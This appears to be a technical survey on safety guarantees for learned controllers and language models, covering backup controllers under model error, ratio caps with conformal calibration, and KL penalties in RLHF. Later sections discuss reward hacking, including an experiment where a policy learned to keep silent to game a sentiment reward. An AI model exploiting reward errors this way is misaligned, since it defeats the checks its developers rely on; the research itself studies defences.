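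## When the backup controller is only approximately verified

The guarantees in the previous sections all rely on some verified fact about the backup controller. Verification can fall short in four ways:

- Engineers proved the controller safe on a model that differs from the real machine.
- The proof holds only in part of the state space.
- There is no proof, only an estimate of how likely the controller is to fail.
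- The backup controller is itself learned, so it changes during training and the evidence for its safety comes from data.

A backup controller's verification is often approximate in several ways at once. For example, a learned backup usually comes with a failure probability, which engineers may have calculated on an inexact model.

### A failure probability instead of a proof

Suppose that the backup controller, acting alone, breaks a safety limit during a run of T steps with probability p. Under random mixing with a fixed weight, all T draws go to the backup controller with probability w^T, as before, and the run then fails with probability p. In the worst case, every other run fails. The blend's failure probability is therefore at most

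w^T p + 1 − w^T,

which is at most p + 1 − w^T. For a run of 500 steps, this simpler bound gives:

| Backup weight w | Bound if the backup fails in 0.1% of runs | Bound if the backup fails in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 39.5% | 44.4% |
| 0.9999 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.99999 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

More weight on the backup lowers the bound, but never below p. The failure probability itself also has a floor, because runs in which only the backup acts contribute w^T p to it, whatever the learned policy would have done. At w = 0.9999 and p = 5%, this contribution is about 4.8%, so even a flawless learned policy could not make this blend much safer than its backup.

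The period a failure probability covers also matters. A 1 in 100,000 chance of failure at each step becomes about 0.5% over 500 steps and 83% over an hour at 50 steps a second.

### Model error in the bounds

An inexact model has the same effect on this bound as a larger learned share. Suppose that when the backup controller acts, the real distribution of the next state is always within a total variation distance α of the model's. We can then pair each real run with a simulated one so that the two agree at each step with probability at least 1 − α. If p̂ is the backup's failure probability in the model, the real blend fails with probability at most

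p̂ + 1 − (w(1 − α))^T.

With α = 0.0001 and T = 500, this is p̂ plus 4.9% even at w = 1. A designer can set the learned share to zero, but reducing α requires improving the model.

This version suits systems with a lot of randomness. For a deterministic machine, where any error makes α equal to 1, it is again better to track distances. In the linear example from earlier, averaging kept the state within (1 − w)D/(1 − r) of where the backup controller would have taken it. If the model's prediction of the next state is also wrong by up to E at every step, the distance from the *predicted* path of the backup controller is at most

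((1 − w)D + E)/(1 − r).

This formula also shows the effect of a proof that covers only part of the state space. Suppose r = 0.9, D = 1, and the proof holds only within a distance of 1 from the predicted path. With an exact model, any w of at least 0.9 keeps the system where the proof applies. With E = 0.05, w must be at least 0.95. At E = 0.1, the backup controller must have full control, and for larger errors the bound gives no guarantee at any weight.

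The H-infinity stability theorem of Cheng and colleagues has the same structure. At w = 1 the learned policy's term vanishes from the radius R, leaving

R = 2‖P‖E/σ,

where E is now the largest model error in the region covered by the proof, and P and σ come from the backup's design.

E grows with the size of that region because it includes the error of the linear approximation. For example, a linear model of a pole replaces sin θ with θ, which introduces an error of about θ³/6. Doubling the largest angle in the region multiplies the largest error by about eight. A larger region can be harder to guarantee than a smaller one, because R may grow faster than the room available for it.

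The theorem can also be much too cautious. In the earlier example with one state variable, ṡ = s + a + d and the backup action is −4s. If the actuator delivers only a fraction q of each commanded action, the model error is 4(1 − q) times the distance from the target. For this system R equals E at w = 1, so the theorem gives a guarantee only if q is above 3/4. But the backup controller produces ṡ = (1 − 4q)s, which is stable for any q above 1/4.

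### Overestimated brakes

A weight that reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set may not keep the system safe if that edge is calculated from an inaccurate model. In the model of the cart approaching a wall, full braking slows the cart at a rate of 1. If the real cart delivers only 80% of every commanded acceleration, it needs a distance of 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 to stop from speed 1, not 0.5. When it is 0.5 from the wall at that speed, the software calculates a margin of zero and gives the backup controller full control, but the cart still hits the wall at a speed of about 0.45.

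Blending starts the braking before the calculated edge, but the cart still hits the wall. Let w = exp(−2h), where h is the calculated margin, and let the learned policy always accelerate towards the wall. A cart that starts at a distance of 1 with speed 1 reaches the calculated edge 0.22 from the wall, still moving at 0.67. It needs a distance of 0.28 to stop, so it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.30. Even under full braking, the calculated margin shrinks at 0.2 times the cart's speed.

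The repair is to subtract the difference between the two stopping distances. At speed s, this is

s²/1.6 − s²/2 = s²/8.

For the cart at a distance of 1 with speed 1, the correction lowers the margin from 0.5 to its true value of 0.375. The corrected margin again shrinks at the rate 2s(1 − w), so it never reaches zero. The extra margin has to depend on speed, because the cart needs 0.125 at speed 1 but 0.5 at speed 2. A constant allowance of 0.125 would be enough only at speeds up to 1.

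The simulated run of the backup controller gives the same result. An acceleration error of 0.2 changes the predicted position by at most 0.1τ² after τ seconds. If the software subtracts this from the predicted distance at every moment, the smallest remaining distance is 0.375, at 1.25 seconds. Engineers only need to know that the braking power is at least 80% of the assumed value.

### Insulin with the wrong patient model

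Tian and colleagues measured how much model error their blend could tolerate in one of their simulated glucose tasks. The controller sets the insulin dose based on the patient's blood glucose after a meal. Insulin acts with a long delay, and too much can be life-threatening. The backup controller plans its doses with a model whose parameters come from measurements of real patients.

Two of the parameters, n and p₂, describe how fast insulin leaves the blood and how fast its effect on glucose wears off. Tian and colleagues varied both rates in the simulated patient but not in the backup's model, and counted failures in the first 100 training episodes. Failures occurred only when n and p₂ were both 3/8 of their assumed values or less.

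Reducing both n and p₂ to 3/8 of their original values makes the eventual effect of a steady insulin dose about seven times as strong, because that effect is proportional to 1/(n × p₂) in the model's equations. The effect also takes 188 minutes instead of 70 to fade to about a third. A controller that does not account for these changes will probably keep injecting insulin when the patient has already had too much.

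An error in one parameter may matter much less. In the paper's main experiment, which had no failures, p₂ was only 35% of its assumed value and n was 71%, but a third parameter made insulin weaker, so a steady dose was only about 1.3 times as strong as the backup controller assumed. The size of each error is a poor guide to the danger because errors can multiply or cancel.

According to Tian and colleagues, the backup controller caused all the failures because it relied on an inaccurate model. The failures stopped once the learned policy and the weight had adapted enough to correct the controller's doses. They conclude that the blend was as safe as the backup controller alone. That is fair but not very reassuring here, because the correction would come too late for a patient whom the controller must not harm even once.

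The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates moderate errors in these parameters. It does not cover patients whose bodies follow different equations, and Tian and colleagues list the need for a reasonably accurate model as a limitation. They suggest updating the model from observations, but note that adjusting every parameter is hard with only a few observations.

### When more backup weight does harm

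Beyond some level of model error, raising w makes the system less safe. The example with one state variable shows this clearly. Let the actuator deliver only a fifth of each commanded action, so that the backup controller, acting alone, gives ṡ = 0.2s and the state runs away from the target. Suppose that the learned policy has trained on the real machine and found the stronger response −10s, which gives ṡ = −s. Their average gives

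ṡ = (1.2w − 1)s.

The system is stable only if w is below 5/6, so a designer who raises w from 0.8 to 0.9 out of caution makes it unstable.

Giving the backup controller more weight when in doubt, as is usual, is right only if the backup is safer than the learned policy on the *real* machine. The method of Tian and colleagues starts with a backup weight of at least 0.999 everywhere, so a badly wrong backup has almost full control at the start of training. The rule of Cheng and colleagues raises the backup's weight when the learner's predictions are poor. If a robot picks up a heavy load, those predictions may suddenly worsen, and the rule then shifts control to a backup designed for a robot without the load.

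Several methods from 2026 estimate the model's error and allow for it. This is more useful than giving the backup controller a low weight, because an untrained policy may be even worse.

### Error bars on the model

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction, narrow near past data and wide elsewhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn how a machine behaves while it is running. The method also needs a linear backup controller and a set, usually around a balanced position, that is forward invariant under that controller.

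Before executing a learned action, the software predicts what would happen if the learned policy acted for one step and the backup controller then took over for N steps. The prediction for each step is an ellipsoid of likely states. The software executes the learned action if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states and the machine is predicted to end up inside the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts, so w is always 0 or 1.

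Each check allows a small failure probability ε_t, and these probabilities add up over the run. With 0.0001 per step and 1,000 steps, the total is 10%. The total includes no separate term for backup failures because the run starts in the invariant set, where the backup controller is certain to be safe.

The guarantee assumes that the dynamics are smooth, the prediction errors are close to Gaussian, and the error bars are wide enough. If the error bars are wide enough only with probability 1 − δ, the total failure probability can be as high as the sum of the failure probabilities allowed at each step, plus δ. Engineers also have to find the invariant set in advance, which normally requires a model. The method can therefore extend a proof from a small region to a larger one, but it cannot correct an error in the original proof.

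The ellipsoids in the paper are also too small for the stated probabilities. Goodall sets their size with the formula for a single normally distributed number, which gives about 4.3 standard deviations for an allowance of 0.001%. For a cart-pole, which has four state variables, an ellipsoid of that size has about a 0.11% chance of missing the true state, more than 100 times the allowance. The chance of crossing any one straight limit is still at most 0.001%, but a machine usually has several limits and each check covers many future moments, so the total chance can be higher. An ellipsoid of about 5.3 standard deviations would be large enough for a single moment.

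An alternative is to simulate many random runs and count the failures. Checking an allowance of 0.001% with 99% confidence takes about 460,000 failure-free runs before every action, by the formula Goodall quotes (the paper's figure of 46,000 is too low by a factor of ten). This is far too slow for real-time control, so a direct calculation is attractive even if it needs larger ellipsoids.

In simulation, the method had no violations on any of ten tasks at the end of training. On seven of them, it had or tied for the best return among the methods without violations. But violations occurred early in training, before the error bars were accurate, so the experiments do not show that the method is safe from the first step.

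The safety check also lowered performance on some tasks. When the cart-pole had to move at a target speed, the protected learner scored an average of 30.7. An unprotected learner scored 171 but was safe only 81% of the time. A simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps, but the safety check rejected the learned action at every step. Goodall attributes the rejections to the limits of the backup controller and the small size of its verified set.

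### Learning the parameters while staying cautious

Engineers often know the equations of a machine but not all the numbers in them, such as its mass or drag. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) starts with a range for each unknown number. As the machine moves, an estimator produces a current estimate of each number and a limit on that estimate's error. The software simulates the backup controller with these estimates and, as in the braking example, subtracts an extra margin, which shrinks as the error limits shrink.

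Their general formula for the margin works for nonlinear systems. Suppose that the remaining errors change the state's rate of change by at most d, and that nearby states drift apart at a relative rate of at most L. The predicted state after τ seconds is then wrong by at most

d(e^{Lτ} − 1)/L.

The exponential makes the formula very conservative over long horizons. For the cart with weak brakes, where d = 0.2 and L = 1, the formula gives an error of 0.34 after one second and 3.8 after three, while the true combined error in position and speed is 0.22 and 1.08. The software therefore cannot use the formula to certify that a cart approaching the wall faster than about 0.8 will turn round, however far away it is. If the estimator reduces d to 0.05, this limit rises to about 2. Daş and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that tighter formulas exist for some systems, including linear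 ones.

The safety theorem requires the true values to lie within the initial ranges. The backup controller must also keep the machine inside the backup set for *every* combination of values in those ranges, so the engineers still need a robust proof for that set. The measurements don't have to be informative. If the machine hardly moves and the estimator learns nothing, the theorem still holds, but the extra margin stays large.

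Daş and colleagues use an optimization-based filter. With the extra margin, the optimization may have no solution, because the reduced safe set need not be invariant under the backup controller. The system can then switch to the backup controller, which keeps it inside the larger, true safe set.

An edge-based blend could use the same margin without this difficulty. If w reaches 1 when the reduced margin is zero, it is also 1 at the edge of the true safe set, because the reduced margin is never larger than the true one. The backup controller has full control there, so the earlier invariance proof applies. The system may leave the reduced set, but it stays in the true one.

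Daş and colleagues tested their filter in a simulation of a drone moving in a vertical plane, close to a wall and a minimum height. Six parameters were uncertain, including mass, drag and gravity, and the simulated drone was about 59% heavier than the original model assumed. A standard filter using that model intervened too late and let the drone drop below the minimum height. The new filter kept the drone within all the limits, and its estimates of the parameters became more accurate during the flight. The test clearly shows the problem and the repair, but it covers only one simulated scenario, with no model errors outside the six parameters.

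### Learning the backup controller

*RECREG* trains a backup policy alongside the task policy, so it does not need a backup controller in advance. The backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. At each step, the system estimates the probability of a violation if it executes the task policy's action and follows the backup policy from then on. If this probability is below the allowance for that step, ε_t, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

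The paper's Theorem 1 assumes that the backup policy's failure probability from the starting state is below a limit ε, and that the step allowances add up to at most ε. It concludes that the whole run fails with probability at most ε. This is not quite right, because the two risks together can exceed ε.

For example, suppose ε is 10% and there are ten steps with an allowance of 1% each. In the starting state, every action has a 9% chance of causing a violation, so the software rejects the task policy's action and the backup policy acts. If no violation occurs, the system moves to a second state where the backup policy is perfectly safe. There, the task policy's action has a 0.9% chance of causing a violation and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The software accepts this action for the remaining nine steps. The conditions of the theorem hold, but the run has about a 16% chance of failing.

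A correct bound is

p + ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ + …,

where p is the backup policy's failure probability from the starting state. To prove this, follow the backup policy's failure probability from the *current* state. On average, it does not change when the backup policy acts. An accepted action raises its average to at most ε_t, so it adds at most ε_t. The total is at most 2ε under the theorem's conditions, and a designer can restore the original limit by allowing ε/2 for each part. As with random mixing, the guarantee consists of the backup's own failure probability plus an allowance for the learned policy.

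The bound holds for any task policy, even if the backup policy is not the safest possible. A safer backup policy allows the task policy more freedom, because more actions pass the check.

Calculating the violation probabilities is harder. If the transition probabilities are known, the software can calculate them exactly, and the guarantee applies from the start of training. Otherwise, *RECREG* estimates either a model or the violation probabilities themselves from experience. For the version with an estimated model, the paper assumes that any excessive risk shows up within some number of steps H. It also requires the total variation distance between the real and estimated next-state distributions to be at most ε′/H everywhere, where ε′ is an error allowance smaller than ε_t. The division by H accounts for model error accumulating over time, as it does in the bound for random mixing.

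That accuracy takes a lot of data. With H = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the distance can be at most 0.001. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, reaching this with 99% confidence takes about 40 million visits to each combination of state and action, according to the standard inequality behind the paper's theorem. Real environments may need far fewer, because most actions lead to only a few possible states. But some combinations are dangerous, and the system has to try them before the guarantee applies.

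In tests on small environments such as grid worlds and a simple Pac-Man, *RECREG* met the required safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger environments. These are the results for the version with known transition probabilities:

| Environment | Required safety | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% |
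| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% |

The shortfall in media streaming is within the measurement error of 0.9 percentage points, so it may be due to chance.

A larger version replaces the table of transition probabilities with a neural network that predicts future states. The researchers tested it on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. In one test, the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This version earned higher returns than the other methods and rarely broke the rules. But its safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, which the paper does not prove.

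## Choosing the permitted deviation from data

A language model that answers medical questions has no equations of motion, and nobody can compute a safe set for it. Its operators may still know from experience that the current version gives harmful answers to about 1% of typical questions, and they may be willing to accept 5%. The current version then serves as the backup controller, which researchers in this area call the *reference policy*. A new version, trained for higher reward, is the learned policy. The operators have to decide how far the system may move from the reference towards the learned policy while keeping the rate of harmful answers at or below 5%.

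### Capping how much likelier an action becomes

Random mixing changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − w, but it can make a rare action many times more likely. If the reference policy takes an action with probability p and the learned policy takes it with probability q, the mixture makes it w + (1 − w)q/p times as likely as the reference does. For a fixed q, this ratio grows without limit as p falls.

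A *ratio cap* b limits the increase more directly. Prinster and colleagues replace each of the learned policy's probabilities with the smaller of q and bp, and then divide by the sum Z of the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that a question has a cautious, a detailed and a harmful answer, with these probabilities:

| Policy | Cautious | Detailed | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
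| Learned | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Random mixing, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.145 | 0.355 |
| Random mixing, w = 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Ratio cap, b = 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

With b = 2, the capped values are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.02. They add up to Z = 0.30, and dividing each by Z gives the last row. Mixing needs a weight of about 0.92 to make the harmful answer equally rare, and at that weight it hardly ever gives the detailed answer.

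Rescaling weakens the cap by raising the limit on the ratio from b to b/Z. Here the limit rises from 2 to 2/0.30, so the harmful answer is 6.7 times as likely as under the reference policy. Even b = 1 allows a ratio of 5 in this example. The capped policy matches the reference only when b falls to the smallest ratio between the two policies, which is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. The capped policy can also give an answer more often than either of the other two policies, as it does here with the detailed answer.

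The cap offers little protection where the two policies barely overlap. Suppose that for another question the reference gives a cautious answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01, while the learned policy gives the cautious answer with probability 0.001 and the harmful one with probability 0.999. With b = 2, the capped values are 0.001 for the cautious answer and 0.02 for the harmful one, so after rescaling the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.95.

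The software can run the capped policy without calculating Z by using *rejection sampling*. It draws an answer from the learned policy, keeps it with probability bp/q (or always, if this exceeds 1), and otherwise discards it and draws again. In the three-answer example, it keeps every cautious answer, 90% of the detailed ones and 3% of the harmful ones, and needs 3.3 draws on average. The software can also draw from the reference policy and keep an answer with probability q/(bp), which takes fewer draws when b is below 1.

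A small change would remove the effect of the rescaling: when the software discards the learned policy's answer, it could execute an answer from the reference policy instead of drawing from the learned policy again. No answer would then be more than b + 1 times as likely as under the reference policy, and the harmful answer would have a probability of about 3% in both examples. However, the guarantee described below does not cover this version.

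Ratio caps suit policies that choose actions at random. If a backup controller always applies one exact force, any other force the learned policy might choose has zero probability under the backup, so the ratio is infinite and no finite cap permits that force.

### Setting the cap from the reference policy's record

Operators would rather state a target failure rate than a ratio. Conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, uses data from the reference policy to convert the target failure rate into a ratio.

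The system first runs the reference policy and records each question, the answer and the answer's *loss*, a measure of harm between 0 and a maximum B. In the example, the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Part of the data can be used to train the learned policy. The rest is *calibration data*, which must not be used in training.

The method then estimates the failure rate for different caps without running the capped policies. If a capped policy makes an answer five times as likely as the reference does, each record of that answer counts five times. This works because both policies' probabilities are known exactly, even though the harmful answers are not known in advance.

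The next answer is not in the data, so the method adds one imaginary record for it. This record has the worst possible loss, B, and the largest weight that any answer could have. Suppose that the calibration data contain 1,000 answers to the question in the first example, of which 900 are cautious, 90 detailed and 10 harmful. The estimates are:

| Cap b | True ratio limit | Actual probability of harm | Estimate with the imaginary record |
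|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1 | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 0.84 | 4.6 | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The method tries the caps in increasing order and stops as soon as the estimate exceeds the target. For a target of 5%, it chooses b = 0.84. With 100 records in the same proportions, the imaginary record would have more influence and the method would choose b = 0.34, which gives a harmful answer 2.6% of the time.

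The search order matters because a larger cap can have a lower estimated risk than a smaller one. If the method tried many caps and chose the largest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated by chance. Requiring every smaller cap to pass as well makes this less likely.

### The guarantee and its stability term

Theorem 4.6 of Prinster and colleagues states that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

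α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the target. The number ε measures the method's *stability*: how much the chosen cap changes, on average and in relative terms, if one record is replaced. With α = 5% and B = 1, an ε of 2% raises the bound to 6.9%, and an ε of 10% raises it to 14.5%.

In the example with 1,000 records, replacing one cautious answer with a harmful one lowers the chosen cap from 0.84 to 0.72, a change of about 16%. Most replacements have a much smaller effect, so the average change is smaller. But ε is an average over data the operators might have drawn, so they cannot calculate it directly from the one dataset they have.

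The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with the cap b. Because the cap is on a ratio, doubling b can at most double or halve the probability of any answer. Prinster and colleagues can therefore prove this smoothness from the policy alone, without assumptions about which answers cause harm.

The theorem assumes that the reference policy itself meets the target. Prinster and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since operators who know little can set a loose target. But a loose target gives a weak guarantee, and it takes a lot of data to show that the reference policy meets a strict one. Even if none of the n records contains harm, the estimate for the reference policy is B/(n + 1). For B = 1, a target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 records, and a target of one in a million needs 999,999.

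The guarantee is an average over questions and over possible calibration datasets. A policy with a 5% failure rate may always fail on a particular 5% of questions, such as those about children's doses. The guarantee also requires the mix of questions to stay the same. If more parents start using the system, its failure rate can rise even though neither policy has changed, and the operators may need to recalibrate.

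When the data come from several rounds with different policies, computing the exact weights requires a sum over all possible orderings of the records, and twenty records have more than two billion billion orderings. Prinster and colleagues instead treat every record as if it came from an average of the past policies, and estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions. The theorem covers only the exact weights, so its guarantee is approximate in these cases.

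*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents a related method that adapts its switching rule while the system runs. The method switches to a learned safe policy when the range of predicted safety values suggests that the normal policy may be unsafe. A theorem limits how often, in the long run, the method misjudges the uncertainty in these predictions. This is weaker than a limit on violations, and the paper describes it as a soft guarantee. In simulation, the method had fewer violations than one with a fixed switching threshold.

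### Experiments with chosen caps

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on *active learning*, in which a program chooses which data to collect next. The three datasets covered a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise from aircraft wing sections (1,503) and medical expenditure (33,005). The program tended to choose the records its model was most uncertain about. The researchers labelled some of the more unusual records infeasible, so this tendency led the program towards infeasible records.

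Each run started with 48 records, about ten of them for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices within the 20% target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without a cap, perhaps because infeasible records also had noisier labels. These results are encouraging given so little data, but the constraint was artificial and the target was lenient.

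The second test was closer to drug design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed changes to sequences of 32 symbols. Certain pairs of neighbouring symbols made a sequence infeasible, just as some real proteins are impossible to produce. The researchers trained the reference policy on about 100,000 sequences from an earlier search, then improved it over 20 rounds. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. The method controlled this rate while the scores improved.

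Moderate control, with targets above 60%, led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the system wasted fewer evaluations. A target of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one laboratory test. Results at that target are weak evidence of how the method performs at the low failure rates a medical system would need.

A third test compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns where the constraints lie. At a target of 40%, the capped version stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the optimizer's randomness, while the optimizer alone exceeded it. The capped version's rewards were similar or better.

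The paper's test on medical answers removed doubtful claims from finished answers instead of capping a policy, so the experiments do not test ratio caps on a large language model. This procedure kept the average share of false claims at or below targets between 0.5% and 10%.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Developers of language models more often penalise deviation than cap it. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the usual method of training from human feedback, which maximises the model's reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is normally proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's own actions.

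One reason for the penalty is that the reward is a learned estimate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this estimate is based on samples from an early version of the model and may be wrong about answers very different from those samples. *Reward hacking* means exploiting such errors to get a high reward for bad behaviour.

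A KL penalty does not cap individual ratios. *GARDO* (2025) gives the formula for the ideal result, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

(reference probability) × exp(reward/penalty weight).

With a penalty weight of 0.1, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as an answer that was equally likely under the reference. If that higher reward is a mistake, the penalty keeps the answer from dominating only when the reference makes it more than about 22,000 times rarer than the alternative.

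A limit on the total divergence has a similar weakness. A policy can make any behaviour certain with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) *nats* (the unit when using natural logarithms), where p is the behaviour's probability under the reference policy. A limit of ten nats therefore lets the policy always produce a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 runs, and twenty nats allow one that it shows once in 485 million. A true ratio limit of 6.7 keeps the divergence below 1.9 nats.

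### When the reference is only an imitation

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this kind of limit may fail even if the reference policy learned from people who would never do the harmful thing. They consider a learned policy that must stay close to an imitator trained on a trusted person's actions.

Imitation training penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to what the person does, but it is less effective at ruling out what the person would never do. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), for example, proves that the KL divergence from the expert to the imitator shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The penalty on the learned policy limits the policy's divergence from the imitator, but these two limits together do not bound the policy's divergence from the expert.

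For example, suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01. If the learned policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

A 1% chance of a bad action may be tolerable, but a learned policy can amplify it. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues shows how this could happen with an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of a person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before and maximises reward from then on, so both fit the data equally well.

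If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator must give reward maximisation at least a one-in-a-billion share of its prediction after the event. A learned policy that switches to that behaviour then adds at most 21 nats to its total deviation from the imitator, however long it continues. The number of bits depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and a real planning program might need many more than 30.

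More demonstrations help surprisingly little. As simple events occur in the demonstrations, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, so it does not prove that current language models behave this way.

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the language model Mixtral served as the reference policy and also played a student in a conversation. The learned policy played the teacher and earned more reward when another program scored the student's replies as more positive. Cohen and colleagues limited the learned policy's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

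The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then usually said nothing either. An empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The learned policy used most of its permitted divergence on the first few replies, after which continued silence was likely under Mixtral itself. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, another language model rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89% of the time.

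Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student like this. They infer, plausibly but without measuring it, that the policy was further from real conversations than from Mixtral. The experiment shows that a limit on total divergence can permit bad behaviour. However, the reward was crude, and the teacher's silence was not a response to a new kind of event.

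A limit on total variation distance would be worse still. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward. It can do this even if the reference is perfect and never takes those actions. Random mixing has the same weakness. A ratio cap or a finite KL limit, however, rules out any action that the reference never takes.

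### Why calibration can succeed where the penalty fails

Cohen and colleagues' argument does not contradict Prinster and colleagues' guarantee, because they start from different premises. In Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control, the reference is the policy that produced the calibration data. The data show how often that policy failed, so it does not matter whether the policy imitates anyone accurately. Cohen and colleagues trust the person being imitated, not the imitator, and are concerned with situations that the data do not contain.

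Suppose a reference policy shows some harmful behaviour once in 22,000 runs, and none of 1,000 calibration records contains it. For a target of 5%, the imaginary record still limits the true ratio to about 53, so the harmful behaviour can occur in at most about 0.24% of runs. A limit of 10 nats could allow it in all of them. If the behaviour would be catastrophic, 0.24% is far too much, and the target would have to be much lower.

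This calculation fails if the learned policy meets a new kind of situation, because the calibration data don't measure its risk there. The cap still applies, but as in the example with two answers, it may allow a high probability of a harmful action if the policies barely overlap. An agent that acts over a long period may also create new situations itself, which would violate the assumption that the mix of questions is stable.

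The cap must also apply to a complete answer or run. If each token can become seven times as likely, a sequence of five tokens can become 16,807 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one participant suspects that the usual penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly affects long-term plans. This is an intuition, but it fits the silent teacher example, in which the later replies add almost nothing to the divergence.

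### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any of several still-plausible models of the person. For example, if one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0, the pessimistic imitator uses 0.90, 0.05 and 0. The remaining 0.05 is the probability that it asks for help.

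If the correct model is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the person's policy. The same reasoning applies to a cap on the probability ratio if the system asks for help instead of rescaling the probabilities.

The drawback is that the system sometimes stops and needs a person to answer, though the probability of this tends to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues do not know how to compute the imitator efficiently and have not tested the idea. They suggest that a group of models might approximate the imitator, but are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group may leave out an important possibility.

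Participants in the forum discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, also object that a system limited to what people might do cannot easily do things that people can't. One argues that a reward can remain meaningful where normal behaviour is a poor guide, such as in curing malaria by unfamiliar means. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. The objection concerns how useful the system can be, and the ordinary penalty would still lack protection even if the objection were correct.

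Later work has found the same trade-off in practice. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties for diverging from a known safe policy, using ten random seeds and two measures of divergence. When the best policy was far from the safe one, often no penalty weight stopped reward hacking without also blocking the improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty limits the system to the performance of a poor reference policy, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

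Some researchers therefore try to correct the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model not to overrate unfamiliar answers, and finds that the KL penalty is then unnecessary in its experiments. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change, because the reward estimate tends to be more accurate for those policies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the theory linking such policies to accurate rewards relies on strong assumptions, including continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward.

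The same paper also proves a limited result in favour of the KL penalty. Keeping the policy close to the reference bounds how much the probability of reward hacking can change, so if the reference rarely hacks and the permitted divergence is small, the policy will rarely hack. A divergence of ten or twenty nats per conversation is far too large for this bound to be useful.
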